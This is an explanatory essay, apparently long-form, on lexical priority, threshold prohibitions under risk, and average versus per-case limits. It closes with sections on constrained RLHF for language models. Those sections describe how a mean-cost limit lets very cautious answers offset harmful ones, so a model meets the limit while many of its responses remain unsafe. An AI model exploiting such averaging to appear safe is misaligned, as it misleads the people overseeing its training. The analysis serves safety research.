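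Neither the minimum nor leximin is noncompensatory in Fishburn's sense, even though the minimum is at the "no compensation" end of the scale. Both rank (0.5, 0.9) above (0.9, 0.4). If the 0.5 falls to 0.3, the ranking reverses, although each option is still better on the same criterion as before. Under both rules, a small gain in the lowest score can also make up for a large loss on another criterion, so (0.2, 0.3) ranks above (0.1, 0.9). They rule out only compensation for a fall in the lowest score.

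### The largest shortfall

The weighted Tchebycheff rule applies the same idea to shortfalls. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best value of every objective, and selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. For the plant, the ideal is a profit of 30 with an exposure of 0.8, which no design achieves. With shortfalls rescaled from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.6 on exposure and 0.4 on profit gives:

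| Design | Exposure shortfall | Profit shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

B wins, and it does so for any weight on exposure between about 0.44 and 0.8.

With suitable weights, the rule can select any Pareto-optimal option. If the ideal point lies slightly beyond the best available values, no shortfall is zero, and each objective can have a weight of 1 divided by the chosen option's shortfall on it. All of that option's weighted shortfalls then equal 1. Another option could have a smaller maximum weighted shortfall only by doing better on every objective, which is impossible because the chosen option is Pareto-optimal.

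Like the minimum, the rule can leave ties between a good option and a better one. The earlier design with B's profit and an exposure of 0.9 has the same profit shortfall as B, so both have a maximum of 0.32. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple, ρ, of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, which favours the safer design here. This technically makes the rule compensatory again. With ρ = 0.001, reducing another weighted shortfall by 1,001 units offsets a one-unit increase in the largest. On a scale from 0 to 1, this compensation matters only when two options are almost tied.

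### Desirability functions

Engineers who use desirability functions first decide how satisfactory each value of each criterion is, on a scale from 0 for unacceptable to 1 for ideal. They then combine the results, usually with a weighted geometric mean. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, uses the curve

d = 1 − cˢ,

where c is the criterion rescaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. With s = 1, a value halfway along the scale has a desirability of 0.5. With s = 2, it has 0.75, and desirability falls fastest near the worst value.

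The trade-off between two criteria now depends on the shapes of both curves as well as the weights. Frommann notes that these two kinds of parameter have different meanings and are not always easy to choose.

### Which points each rule selects

Frommann compared four scoring rules on two trade-off curves, or fronts. Both criteria run from 0 to 1, and smaller is better. The convex front, c₂ = (4/3) × [1/(1 + c₁)² − 1/4], bends towards the ideal point. The concave front, c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁², bends away from it, so only its two ends are supported points.

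Frommann tested a weighted sum, the Tchebycheff rule with ρ = 0.001, a desirability function with s = 2, and a set of fuzzy rules. The fuzzy method classes each criterion as desirable, tolerable or undesirable to some degree between 0 and 1, and combines the degrees with if–then rules. The main if–then rule makes the result desirable if both criteria are close to a reference point that the user chooses. Frommann gave each scoring rule 99 settings of its main parameter, from 0.01 to 0.99, and recorded which of 10,001 points on the front each setting selected.

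| Rule | Convex front | Concave front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | Interior points, but many settings at or near the ends | The two ends only |
| Tchebycheff | Spread out, slightly denser near the balanced point | Almost the whole front |
| Desirability | Mostly near the balanced point | Interior points, mostly near the balanced point |
| Fuzzy rules | Almost all near the balanced point | Almost the whole front, evenly |

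The balanced point is where c₁ and c₂ are equal, at about 0.37 on the convex front and 0.56 on the concave one.

Even on the convex front, where a weighted sum can reach every point, over half of the 99 weights select one of the two ends. The front's slope ranges only from −2.67 to −0.33, so any weight on c₁ of 0.25 or less selects one end and any weight of 0.73 or more the other. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that linear aggregation tends towards extreme solutions.

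The desirability function avoids the ends because one criterion has a desirability of zero there. On the concave front, Frommann's settings only give values of c₁ from about 0.07 to 0.95.

The fuzzy results depended heavily on the exact rules. When the main rule made the result "tolerable" instead of "desirable", every setting on the concave front selected the end where c₁ is 0. When Frommann kept the original wording but added a rule that the result is undesirable if either criterion is, the selected points formed a narrow cluster around the balanced point. The added rule applies by degrees, so it acts as a graded penalty even though it is worded like a veto. The reference point also lay exactly on the front, which a user would not normally know. *Rule-Induced Behavior of Fuzzy Scalar Objective Functions for Reliable Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2026), which uses the same two fronts,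 calls this arrangement diagnostic rather than practical.

Geometry determines which points the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff rule can reach, so those results should hold for any front of the same shape. How densely the points cluster depends on settings that Frommann kept fixed, such as s = 2. Neither front had a limit that the selected point had to satisfy.

### What a total can guarantee about a limit

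A rule that allows no compensation can still select a design that exceeds a limit if the scores don't take that limit into account. When the list includes the design with no profit and an exposure of 3.4, B scores 0.92 for exposure and 0.47 for profit, while C scores 0.69 and 1. Leximin selects C because its lowest score is higher than B's, even though C's exposure is 60% above the limit.

One way to bring in the limits is to set a pass mark. Suppose an analyst has three criteria, each with a limit, and scales them so that an option meets a limit if its score is at least 0.6. Under the minimum, a total of 0.6 or more then means that the option meets every limit. The other means need a higher pass mark to guarantee the same thing, even with scores capped at 1:

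| Mean | Pass mark that guarantees 0.6 on each of three criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.867 |
| Geometric | 0.843 |
| Harmonic | 0.818 |
| Minimum | 0.6 |

An option with scores of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) meets all three limits comfortably but fails three of these four pass marks. Lowering the mark to 0.6 would admit every option that meets the limits, but under the geometric mean it would also admit (1, 1, 0.216). Only the minimum has a pass mark that separates the options that meet the limits from those that don't. If scores have no cap, a pass mark on the geometric mean guarantees only that every score is above zero, and a pass mark on the arithmetic mean guarantees nothing about any single score.

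Another way is to make the exposure score zero at the limit, since a geometric mean never compensates for a zero. Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 1 at an exposure of 0.8 to 0 at 1.0, and stays at 0 beyond that. C's total is then zero at any profit, but B's is also zero because its exposure is exactly 1.0, so the firm builds A. A design with an exposure of 0.999 would have a positive total, but its exposure score would be only 0.005. If the profit score were proportional to profit, that design would need 200 times A's profit to match A's total.

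Compliant designs avoid this penalty if exposure scores 1 up to the limit and 0 above it. A and B then differ only in profit, and B scores higher. The geometric mean now acts exactly like a constraint, so it doesn't rank the designs that exceed the limit.

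## Does a strict priority survive uncertainty about outcomes?

So far the firm has known each design's exposure before choosing. A strict priority on violations was reasonable then because all designs within the limit tied at zero violation, so the firm could choose between them on profit. Usually, though, the firm has only a forecast of exposure. Nearly every design then has some chance of exceeding the limit, and two designs hardly ever have the same chance, so the firm can rarely choose on profit.

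Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A design with a forecast exposure of 0.80 has a 0.0032% chance of exceeding the limit of 1.0, and a design at 0.79 has a 0.0013% chance. A firm that compares the chance of a violation first must choose the design at 0.79, even if the one at 0.80 would earn a thousand times as much. Keeney and Raiffa's objection to strict priority on exposure therefore also applies to strict priority on the chance of a violation. If the firm may also build nothing, it must choose that option, because any plant it builds has some chance of exceeding the limit.

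### The axiom that strict priority breaks

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, scores an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O).

Expected utility theory rests on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, a utility function with finite values represents them. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses one of these, the continuity axiom, as the point where strict priorities conflict with the theory. For any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, the axiom requires some probability p at which the middle outcome for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. This puts all outcomes on one scale, so if the best has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the middle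 has a utility of p.

Under a strict priority, no value of p makes a firm indifferent between the middle outcome and the gamble. Let the middle outcome be B, with a profit of 14 and no violation. The gamble pays a profit of 30 either way, but with probability 1 − p it also brings a violation of 0.6. A firm that puts violations first prefers B whenever p is below 1, and prefers the gamble when p equals 1.

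Defenders of the axiom say people accept such gambles all the time. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet they cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Smith answers that the two risks differ in kind, because a death on a quiet street, unlike a death in a lottery, would need some special explanation.

Giving up continuity while keeping the other axioms leads to lexicographic expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the possibility in 1947, and Hausner worked it out in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954). Each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of a single number, so Debreu's theorem about single scores is no obstacle. The decision-maker averages each item on the list separately,

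EUᵢ(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × uᵢ(O),

then compares acts on EU₁ and turns to EU₂ only if they tie. For the firm, u₁ would be the violation with its sign reversed and u₂ the profit.

### Infinite penalties

People who want to forbid something absolutely often give it an infinite penalty instead. Without uncertainty, this amounts to excluding the option. Under uncertainty it fails, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medications would each cure the disease, but each might trigger a fatal reaction:

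| Choice | Chance of death | Expected utility with an infinite penalty | Lexicographic expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication 1 | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Medication 2 | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Medication 3 | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| No treatment | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

With the infinite penalty, all four choices tie, so the doctor may let the patient die. Hausner's lists rank the choices correctly.

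Lexicographic expected utility is a consistent theory, but it lets the smallest risk to the top priority override everything else. If a death has the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), nobody may drive to a pharmacy to relieve any number of headaches, even if the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 10 million. Lower priorities, such as profit or headache relief, become almost irrelevant.

### The argument against absolute prohibitions

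In moral philosophy the same difficulty affects absolute prohibitions, which forbid a kind of act however much good it would do. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with the case of a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose it is always wrong to kill someone who poses a threat by accident, but not someone who does so on purpose, and nobody can be sure whether the skier is acting on purpose.

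Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration priority over any amount of another. He sees three possible responses to a probability p of violating the higher consideration:

- The prohibition applies whenever p is above zero. Almost any act might break some forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make almost every act wrong.
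- The prohibition applies only when p is 1. Almost nothing is certain, so it would almost never apply. The firm could build a plant with a 99.9% chance of exceeding the limit if the profit were high enough.
- The prohibition applies when p is above some threshold t. Below t, a large enough benefit can justify the act.

The threshold looks like the sensible compromise, but it can forbid a pair of acts while permitting each of them.

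### Two sites

Suppose the firm sets t at 1% and wants to build plants at two sites, North and South, using a very profitable design. Each plant has an independent 0.6% chance of exceeding the limit. Each passes on its own, but the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%, so building both fails. Lowering t doesn't help, because two independent risks just below any small threshold combine to almost twice that threshold.

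Huemer argues that this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb that is defused if one cuts either of two wires but explodes if one cuts both. North and South don't interact in this way.

A priority that requires something instead of forbidding it leads to the opposite contradiction. Huemer's example is a donor with $20,000 who prioritises creating masterpieces over helping people whose lives are barely worth living. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a slightly lower chance than t of producing a masterpiece. Each gift should go to the poor if the two are considered separately, but both should go to the artists if they are considered together.

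The choice of t also looks arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive it from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, someone with tickets to a game may have promised to help a friend paint her house:

| Option | Value if there was a promise | Value if there was no promise |
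| --- | --- | --- |
| Help paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

If the chance of a promise is p, painting has probability p of reaching 20 or more, and the game has probability 1 − p. Painting does at least as well at every other level, so it dominates exactly when p is 0.5 or more. This gives a threshold that nobody has to choose, but it is lenient. It also depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If painting were worth 5 with or without a promise, it would dominate only if the promise were certain. The problem of combined acts also remains, since two acts that each carry a 40% risk carry a 64% risk together. Tarsney offers an answer but calls it "intuitively imperfect".

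### Applying the threshold to the whole plan

The firm could apply the 1% to everything it builds taken together, not just to each plant. It may then build at North or at South, but not both. This satisfies Huemer's principle, because each plant is now permissible only if the firm doesn't build the other.

Huemer objects that the reply fails for large numbers of acts. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t, or 1 in 100,000 if t is 1%. Over a million convictions close to that standard, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is about 99.995%, so the rule would forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society.

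It is also unclear whose acts count. If everyone's acts count, each conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next. If only one's own acts count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs 95%.

These objections are weaker for a firm, because its building programme has an owner, a budget and an end date. The firm can decide that 1% covers the whole programme, so with 100 sites, each plant's chance of exceeding the limit could be no more than about 0.01%. But the firm could also split the programme into a hundred projects of one plant each and use the full 1% on every one, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing between these divisions.

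### Assessing the risk to each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends a threshold for prohibitions that rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. If North and South have separate workforces, nobody is at risk from both plants. Each worker faces a 0.6% chance of harm, so the firm may build both.

If the same crew works at both sites, each member faces the full 1.196% and the contradiction returns. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, but his main objection is that the rule can favour the worse act. For example, a soldier in a just war can end it by any of three tactics, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He may impose a risk of at most 10% on any innocent person.

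| Tactic | Possible innocent deaths | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 10.1% chance of 1 | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building | 10% chance of 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random | 1 million for certain | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The rule forbids only the shooting. If the soldier can't bomb the building, he has to destroy a city.

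Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a similar case. Driving to buy running shoes would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person within an hour, who could be anyone on earth. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, small enough to ignore on an ordinary errand, yet the trip is clearly wrong. When someone dies, that person has a complaint that the driver could have foreseen.

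A limit on each worker's risk is still useful, because it stops a firm from concentrating danger on a few people. But it needs to be combined with a limit on the total risk.

### Prohibiting only what someone intends

Another way to avoid the threshold is to forbid only intentional harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot may never aim at civilians but may sometimes bomb a military target knowing that civilians will die. The pilot can't be sure who will die but, on this view, can be sure of his own aims, so he can follow the rule even if no risk of breaking it is allowed.

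Jackson and Smith deny that people are ever certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks a rule about conscious intentions might deal with that, but he raises a different objection. Someone may intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so applying the rule again requires a probability. A defender could reply that the rule covers only harm intended as harm to an innocent person. But a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could then plead that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent.

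The rule permits both plants because the firm doesn't intend to exceed the limit at either. It also permits C, which is certain to exceed the limit, because the firm's aim is profit and it foresees the exposure without intending it. A prohibition on intended violations therefore avoids the two-site contradiction only because it no longer enforces the limit.

### Tying the rule to knowledge

Tenenbaum argues that the mistake is multiplying values by probabilities at all. In his account, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and what people know determines which acts are open to them. A host whose guest may be vegetarian should find out rather than calculate the expected offence. If finding out is impossible, the duty to serve vegetarians a vegetarian meal no longer applies in the same form. Risk changes what kind of act someone performs, so killing, endangering a life and imposing a trivial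 risk fall under different rules. In his sample set, only the rule against killing is non-compensable, while endangering a life requires a very significant good and a small good can justify a trivial risk.

The account permits both plants if the firm knows that North will meet the limit and knows that South will. It doesn't use probabilities, so none can add up to more than 1%. Whether the firm can know this when there is a 0.6% chance of a violation depends partly on what is at stake. Tenenbaum describes a llama owner who knows that his llama doesn't spit and lets children pet it for $20. If he learns that one child would be in agony for life if the llama spat on her, he can arguably no longer claim to know that it won't. The potential harm affects what counts as knowledge, but the $20 doesn't, so charging more would not make it permissible to let her pet the llama.

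The difficulty returns when there are many acts. With 500 plants, the chance of at least one violation is about 95%, so the firm might know of each plant that it will meet the limit and still expect at least one to fail. Tenenbaum accepts this and, in effect, rejects Huemer's principle. In his example, someone takes a dog to work, where one unidentified colleague has an allergy that would flare up only if the colleague were stuck in a lift with the owner and the dog. An occasional ride is acceptable. But if the owner becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the series of rides is wrong, even though each ride alone would be permissible, because performing the series is a further act with its own moral status.

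This fits how people think about repeated risks. A careful cyclist may reasonably ride to one concert but decide against cycling to work for ten years. But the account doesn't specify how many rides are too many, or whether two plants are like one concert or ten years of commuting. Tenenbaum regards vague boundaries as an advantage, because no tiny change in risk then makes a forbidden act permissible. He also thinks a rescuer may toss a coin between two groups of three drowning people when the chances of reaching them in time are 97% and 98%. A strict priority on expected lives saved would forbid the coin toss. The drawback of vague boundaries is that the firm and an inspector can disagree about 20 sites with no calculation to settle it.

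### Ignoring very small chances

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance if decision-makers ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise lists guidance for absolutist theories among the problems this policy solves. Decision-makers remove every outcome with a probability below a threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and use these to calculate lexicographic expected utilities. The drive to the pharmacy becomes permissible because the probability of a fatal accident is below the threshold.

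The result depends on how finely the decision-maker divides the outcomes. In the two-site case, the firm might list them like this:

| Outcome of building both | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Neither plant exceeds the limit | 98.80% |
| Only North does | 0.596% |
| Only South does | 0.596% |
| Both do | 0.0036% |

Every violation on this list has a probability below 1%, so the firm ignores them all and builds both plants. If it merges the last three rows into "at least one violation", the probability of that event is 1.196%, so the firm has to count it, and profit cannot make up for it.

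If a rule ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, its verdict can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Smith illustrates this with a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and a threshold of 1 in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold, but the chance of handing over any particular pill is 1 in 10 million. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, all 10 million fall below the threshold and no outcomes are left to average. Lee-Stronach's version compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so at least one always remains, but Smith shows that a finer division can still change the verdict.

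His own remedy is to decide what to ignore by abnormality instead of probability. An outcome is abnormal if it would need special explanation, such as a brake failure. Probabilities add up when outcomes are merged, but "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of X and Y. So if an outcome cannot be ignored, dividing it more finely always leaves at least one part that cannot be ignored either. Drawing a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, so under this rule nobody may give someone a randomly drawn pill for a headache, even if only one in a billion is poisoned.

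If a violation at either site would require a rare equipment failure, the firm can ignore the possibility at North, at South and at both together, and the contradiction disappears. If the 0.6% reflects ordinary variation in exposure, the firm can't ignore it even at one site. But the rule has the same problem with 500 sites. When each failure is abnormal, "at least one failure" is equally abnormal, and the firm may ignore it even though its probability is 95%. Smith acknowledges that his rule can permit people to ignore a highly probable outcome, and he finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and holds only that people may ignore such outcomes, not that they must.

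### Limiting what a gain can be worth

Huemer recommends giving up strict priority, which leaves an ordinary compensable penalty. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has the weight p × W. Two plants, each with a 0.6% chance of a violation, then count for 0.012W together, twice as much as one, and there is no threshold for the pair to cross.

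A firm that maximises expected utility can keep part of the priority by limiting how much the gain can be worth. Smith describes a version in which each extra headache counts for less than the one before, so that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. He objects that this values different people's pain differently. That objection has little force when the gain is profit, because many firms would say that extra profit matters less as they earn more.

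Suppose a design's score is p/(p + 10), as before, where p is its profit, minus about 69.4 times its violation. The profit term never reaches 1 and B scores 0.583, so further profit can add less than 0.417. A 1% chance of a violation of 0.6 lowers the expected score by 0.01 × 0.6 × 69.4, also 0.417, so no profit can make up for it. A 0.6% chance lowers it by 0.25, and a design with that risk has a higher expected score than B if its profit is above 50.

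Now suppose the firm could build B at both sites, for a total profit of 28 and a score of 0.737. Using the riskier design at one site would raise the score only if total profit exceeded 750. Using it at both would lower the score by 0.5, more than any increase in profit could add. Whether the riskier design is acceptable at North therefore depends on what the firm does at South, which is consistent with Huemer's principle.

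One drawback is that the greatest risk that profit can justify is no longer fixed at 1%. It falls to about 0.63% once the firm has a safe profit of 28, because less room remains below the maximum. The firm also has to accept that profit can offset small risks, which strict priority was meant to prevent.

All the usable rules make that concession in some form. A limit on the risk of a whole programme lets the firm choose by profit among programmes that stay below it, and Tenenbaum's rules let small benefits justify trivial risks. For the plant, the most practical choice is a limit on the total chance of a violation across a programme defined in advance, with a second limit on the risk to each worker. No amount of profit justifies exceeding either limit, but the firm has to justify both figures and how it defines the programme. Giving priority to every reduction in risk, however small, is logically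 consistent, but a firm that did so would build nothing.

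## Can a violation hide inside an average that meets its limit?

A limit on an average lets low values offset high ones. Suppose a firm requires the average daily exposure at its plant to be no more than 1. If exposure is 0 on 90% of days and 9 on the other 10%, the average is 0.9, so the plant meets the limit even though its workers face nine times that level on one day in ten.

No amount of profit can make up for an average above 1, so the limit is non-compensable in that respect. But the average is itself a sum of the cases, weighted by probability, so low values can offset high ones. A day at 9 exceeds the limit by 8, yet nine days at 0 bring the ten-day average down to 0.9, which meets the limit.

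If the quantity can't be negative, a mean of 1 or less implies that at most one case in nine reaches 9 and at most one in 90 reaches 90. This bound doesn't hold for quantities that can be negative. For example, the mean is 1 when half the cases are 12 and the other half are −10.

### Four limits on the same cost

Let the cost C be whatever quantity the limit applies to, such as a day's exposure. The firm could limit it in four ways:

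- A limit on the mean requires E[C] ≤ 1.
- A probability limit requires Pr(C > 1) ≤ δ, where the firm chooses δ.
- A limit on the mean of the worst tenth, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), requires that mean to be at most 1.
- A limit on every case requires Pr(C > 1) = 0.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, relate the first three through the quantile function Q(q), the level that the cost stays at or below in a share q of cases. The mean averages Q over all q from 0 to 1. CVaR averages only the top part,

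CVaR = (1/(1 − α)) × ∫ Q(q) dq, for q from α to 1,

where α = 0.9 gives the worst tenth. A probability limit depends on a single quantile, because Pr(C > 1) ≤ δ means the same as Q(1 − δ) ≤ 1. That quantile is called value at risk.

| Cost | Mean | Chance of exceeding 1 | Mean of worst tenth | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in 90% of cases, 9 in 10% | 0.9 | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 0 in 99%, 90 in 1% | 0.9 | 1% | 9 | 90 |
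| 0 in 99%, 10 in 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in every case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows meet the limit on the mean. A 5% limit on the probability of violation rejects only the first row, although the violations in the second are much larger, because the limit restricts how often violations occur, regardless of their size. Raising the limit to δ = 10% would allow the first row too.

The CVaR limit rejects the first two rows. It also guarantees that fewer than 10% of cases exceed 1, because if 10% did, the mean of the worst tenth would exceed 1 too. But it accepts the third row, where one case in a hundred reaches 10, because the rest of the worst tenth are zeros, which bring its mean down to 1. Only the limit on every case rejects all three rows with violations.

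### What the stricter limits cost

Checking the four limits takes different amounts of data. In the first row, the firm would need about 2,000 cases to be 95% confident that the mean is below 1. In the second row, with the same mean, it would need about 22,000, because rare, large costs make the sample average less reliable.

About 300 cases without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a violation is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. CVaR is harder to estimate because it depends on only the worst tenth of cases. A sample of 100 from the second row has a 37% chance of containing no costs of 90, in which case the estimate is 0 instead of 9. No sample can show that every case will meet the limit. The firm would need proof that the cost can't exceed 1, or equipment that shuts the plant down before it does.

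Stricter limits also reduce profit. Suppose the plant earns 10 on a day with no exposure and 28 on a day with an exposure of 9, and the firm chooses how often to run it each way.

| Limit | Largest share of days at 9 | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean at most 1 | 11.1% | 12.0 |
| Chance of exceeding 1 at most 5% | 5% | 10.9 |
| Mean of worst tenth at most 1 | 1.1% | 10.2 |
| Every day at most 1 | 0% | 10.0 |

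How much profit the firm loses by applying the limit to every day instead of to the mean depends on its other options. If it had a third setting with an exposure of 1 and a profit of 11.5, it would lose only 0.5.

### Adding several limits together

The same offsetting occurs when a firm combines several constraints into one total. Suppose design C's exposure is 60% above its limit, while its water use and noise are each 35% below theirs. The differences add up to −10%, so C passes if the only limit is on the total.

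To prevent this, the firm can cut each difference off at zero before adding:

total violation = Σ max(0, quantityᵢ − limitᵢ) / limitᵢ.

C's total is then 60%, and its unused water allowance no longer lowers that total. Requiring the total to be zero is the same as enforcing each limit separately.

If no design has a total of zero, or the firm tolerates a small positive total, violations can still offset one another. A design that exceeds one limit by 50% has a smaller total than a design that exceeds three limits by 20% each. Comparing the largest violations or the sums of squared violations reverses that ranking.

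The order of operations matters for averages too. If the firm averages the daily exposures of 0 and 9 first, the violation is max(0, 0.9 − 1), which is zero. If it calculates each day's excess over the limit first and then averages, the violation is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Requiring the second figure to be zero applies the limit to every day. Allowing it to reach 0.1 would permit an exposure of 2 on 10% of days or 11 on 1% of days.

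### When the best policy breaks the limit on purpose

In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker repeatedly observes the state of a system and chooses an action using a rule called a policy. Each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits on the expected total or average of one or more costs. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a single decision-maker with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, who minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits.

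Under limits of this kind, the best policy may be to choose at random between a compliant action and a violating one. Suppose the plant can switch each day between the settings of designs A, B and C, and its average exposure must not exceed 1.0. Running at B every day earns 14 and never breaks the limit. The earlier mixture of three-quarters A and one-quarter C, spread over days instead of sites, earns 15 at the same average exposure. The most profitable policy under the average limit therefore exceeds 1.0 on a quarter of days.

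The firm never needs to mix more than two settings. Average profit and average exposure are both sums of the settings' values, weighted by the share of days each setting is used, so finding the best shares is a linear program. Besides being non-negative, the shares must meet two constraints, which are that they sum to 1 and that average exposure stays within its limit. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, where having only two constraints means that at most two shares are above zero.

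*Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) proves a general version, in which a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies is enough for m limits on average costs. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, in systems with finitely many states and actions, a policy subject to K limits never needs to randomise in more than K states.

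The mixture can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the firm carries it out. If it draws lots once for each site, workers at a quarter of its sites face 1.6 every day, but if it draws lots every morning, every worker's exposure averages 1.0 over time. When harm depends only on accumulated exposure, the daily mixture is as safe as B and more profitable, so the firm should limit the average. When a single day at 1.6 does damage, the firm should limit each day's exposure.

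A constrained Markov decision process can also limit the probability of a violation if the modeller changes the cost. If the cost is 1 on days when exposure exceeds 1.0 and 0 on other days, the average cost is the share of days in violation. With a limit of zero on that average, the firm runs at B every day.

### A limit on harm in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of responses people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turns harmlessness into a constraint. Annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so a positive cost predicts harm and a negative cost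 predicts safety.

Dai and colleagues start with a limit on every case. They want the highest expected reward subject to a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then explain that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, and substitute

E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where d is an adjustable margin. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for this relaxation, which it notes is common. Dai and colleagues say that d controls the probability of harmful responses, but it actually controls the mean cost, and the same mean can go with many different probabilities.

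Dai and colleagues enforce the limit with an adjustable multiplier. They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, so violations can fall sharply under a limit on the mean. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from the constraint, because each round also used new human judgements, and from the second round the researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers.

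### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show how a mean can hide a violation, which they call "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although its second answer is harmful. Because costs can be far below zero, an extremely cautious answer can lower the mean enough to meet the limit without making the other answer any less harmful.

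One direct test started with a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on each violation reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The penalised score in rectified policy optimisation is

reward − λ × max(0, cost).

"Rectified" refers to the cutoff at zero. After each step, the algorithm adds a multiple of the average violation to λ, so λ never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can grow without bound, the problem is equivalent to a limit on every response. In practice they cap λ to keep training under control, so the penalty remains compensable.

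They compared the method with Safe RLHF on two models, using cost and reward models from the Safe RLHF project as judges:

| Starting model | Further training | Mean cost | Responses with cost of at most 0 | Change in helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
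| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

An average can meet its limit even when some individual responses exceed it. After Safe RLHF, for example, the Llama model had a mean cost well below zero, yet 23% of its responses exceeded the limit.

These results are weaker evidence that the cutoff caused the improvement. The rectified method also lowered the mean cost, so the improvement may have come from penalising harm more heavily overall. A cleaner test would compare models with the same mean cost. The Alpaca results come closest to that, but for that comparison Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released instead of training one under matching conditions.

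The researchers also used the same cost model for training and scoring. They separately asked GPT-4 to judge responses to a mostly different set of prompts. It rated 72% of the rectified Alpaca model's responses as safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. This check also favoured the rectified model, but more than a quarter of its responses still failed.

### Limits on the worst responses

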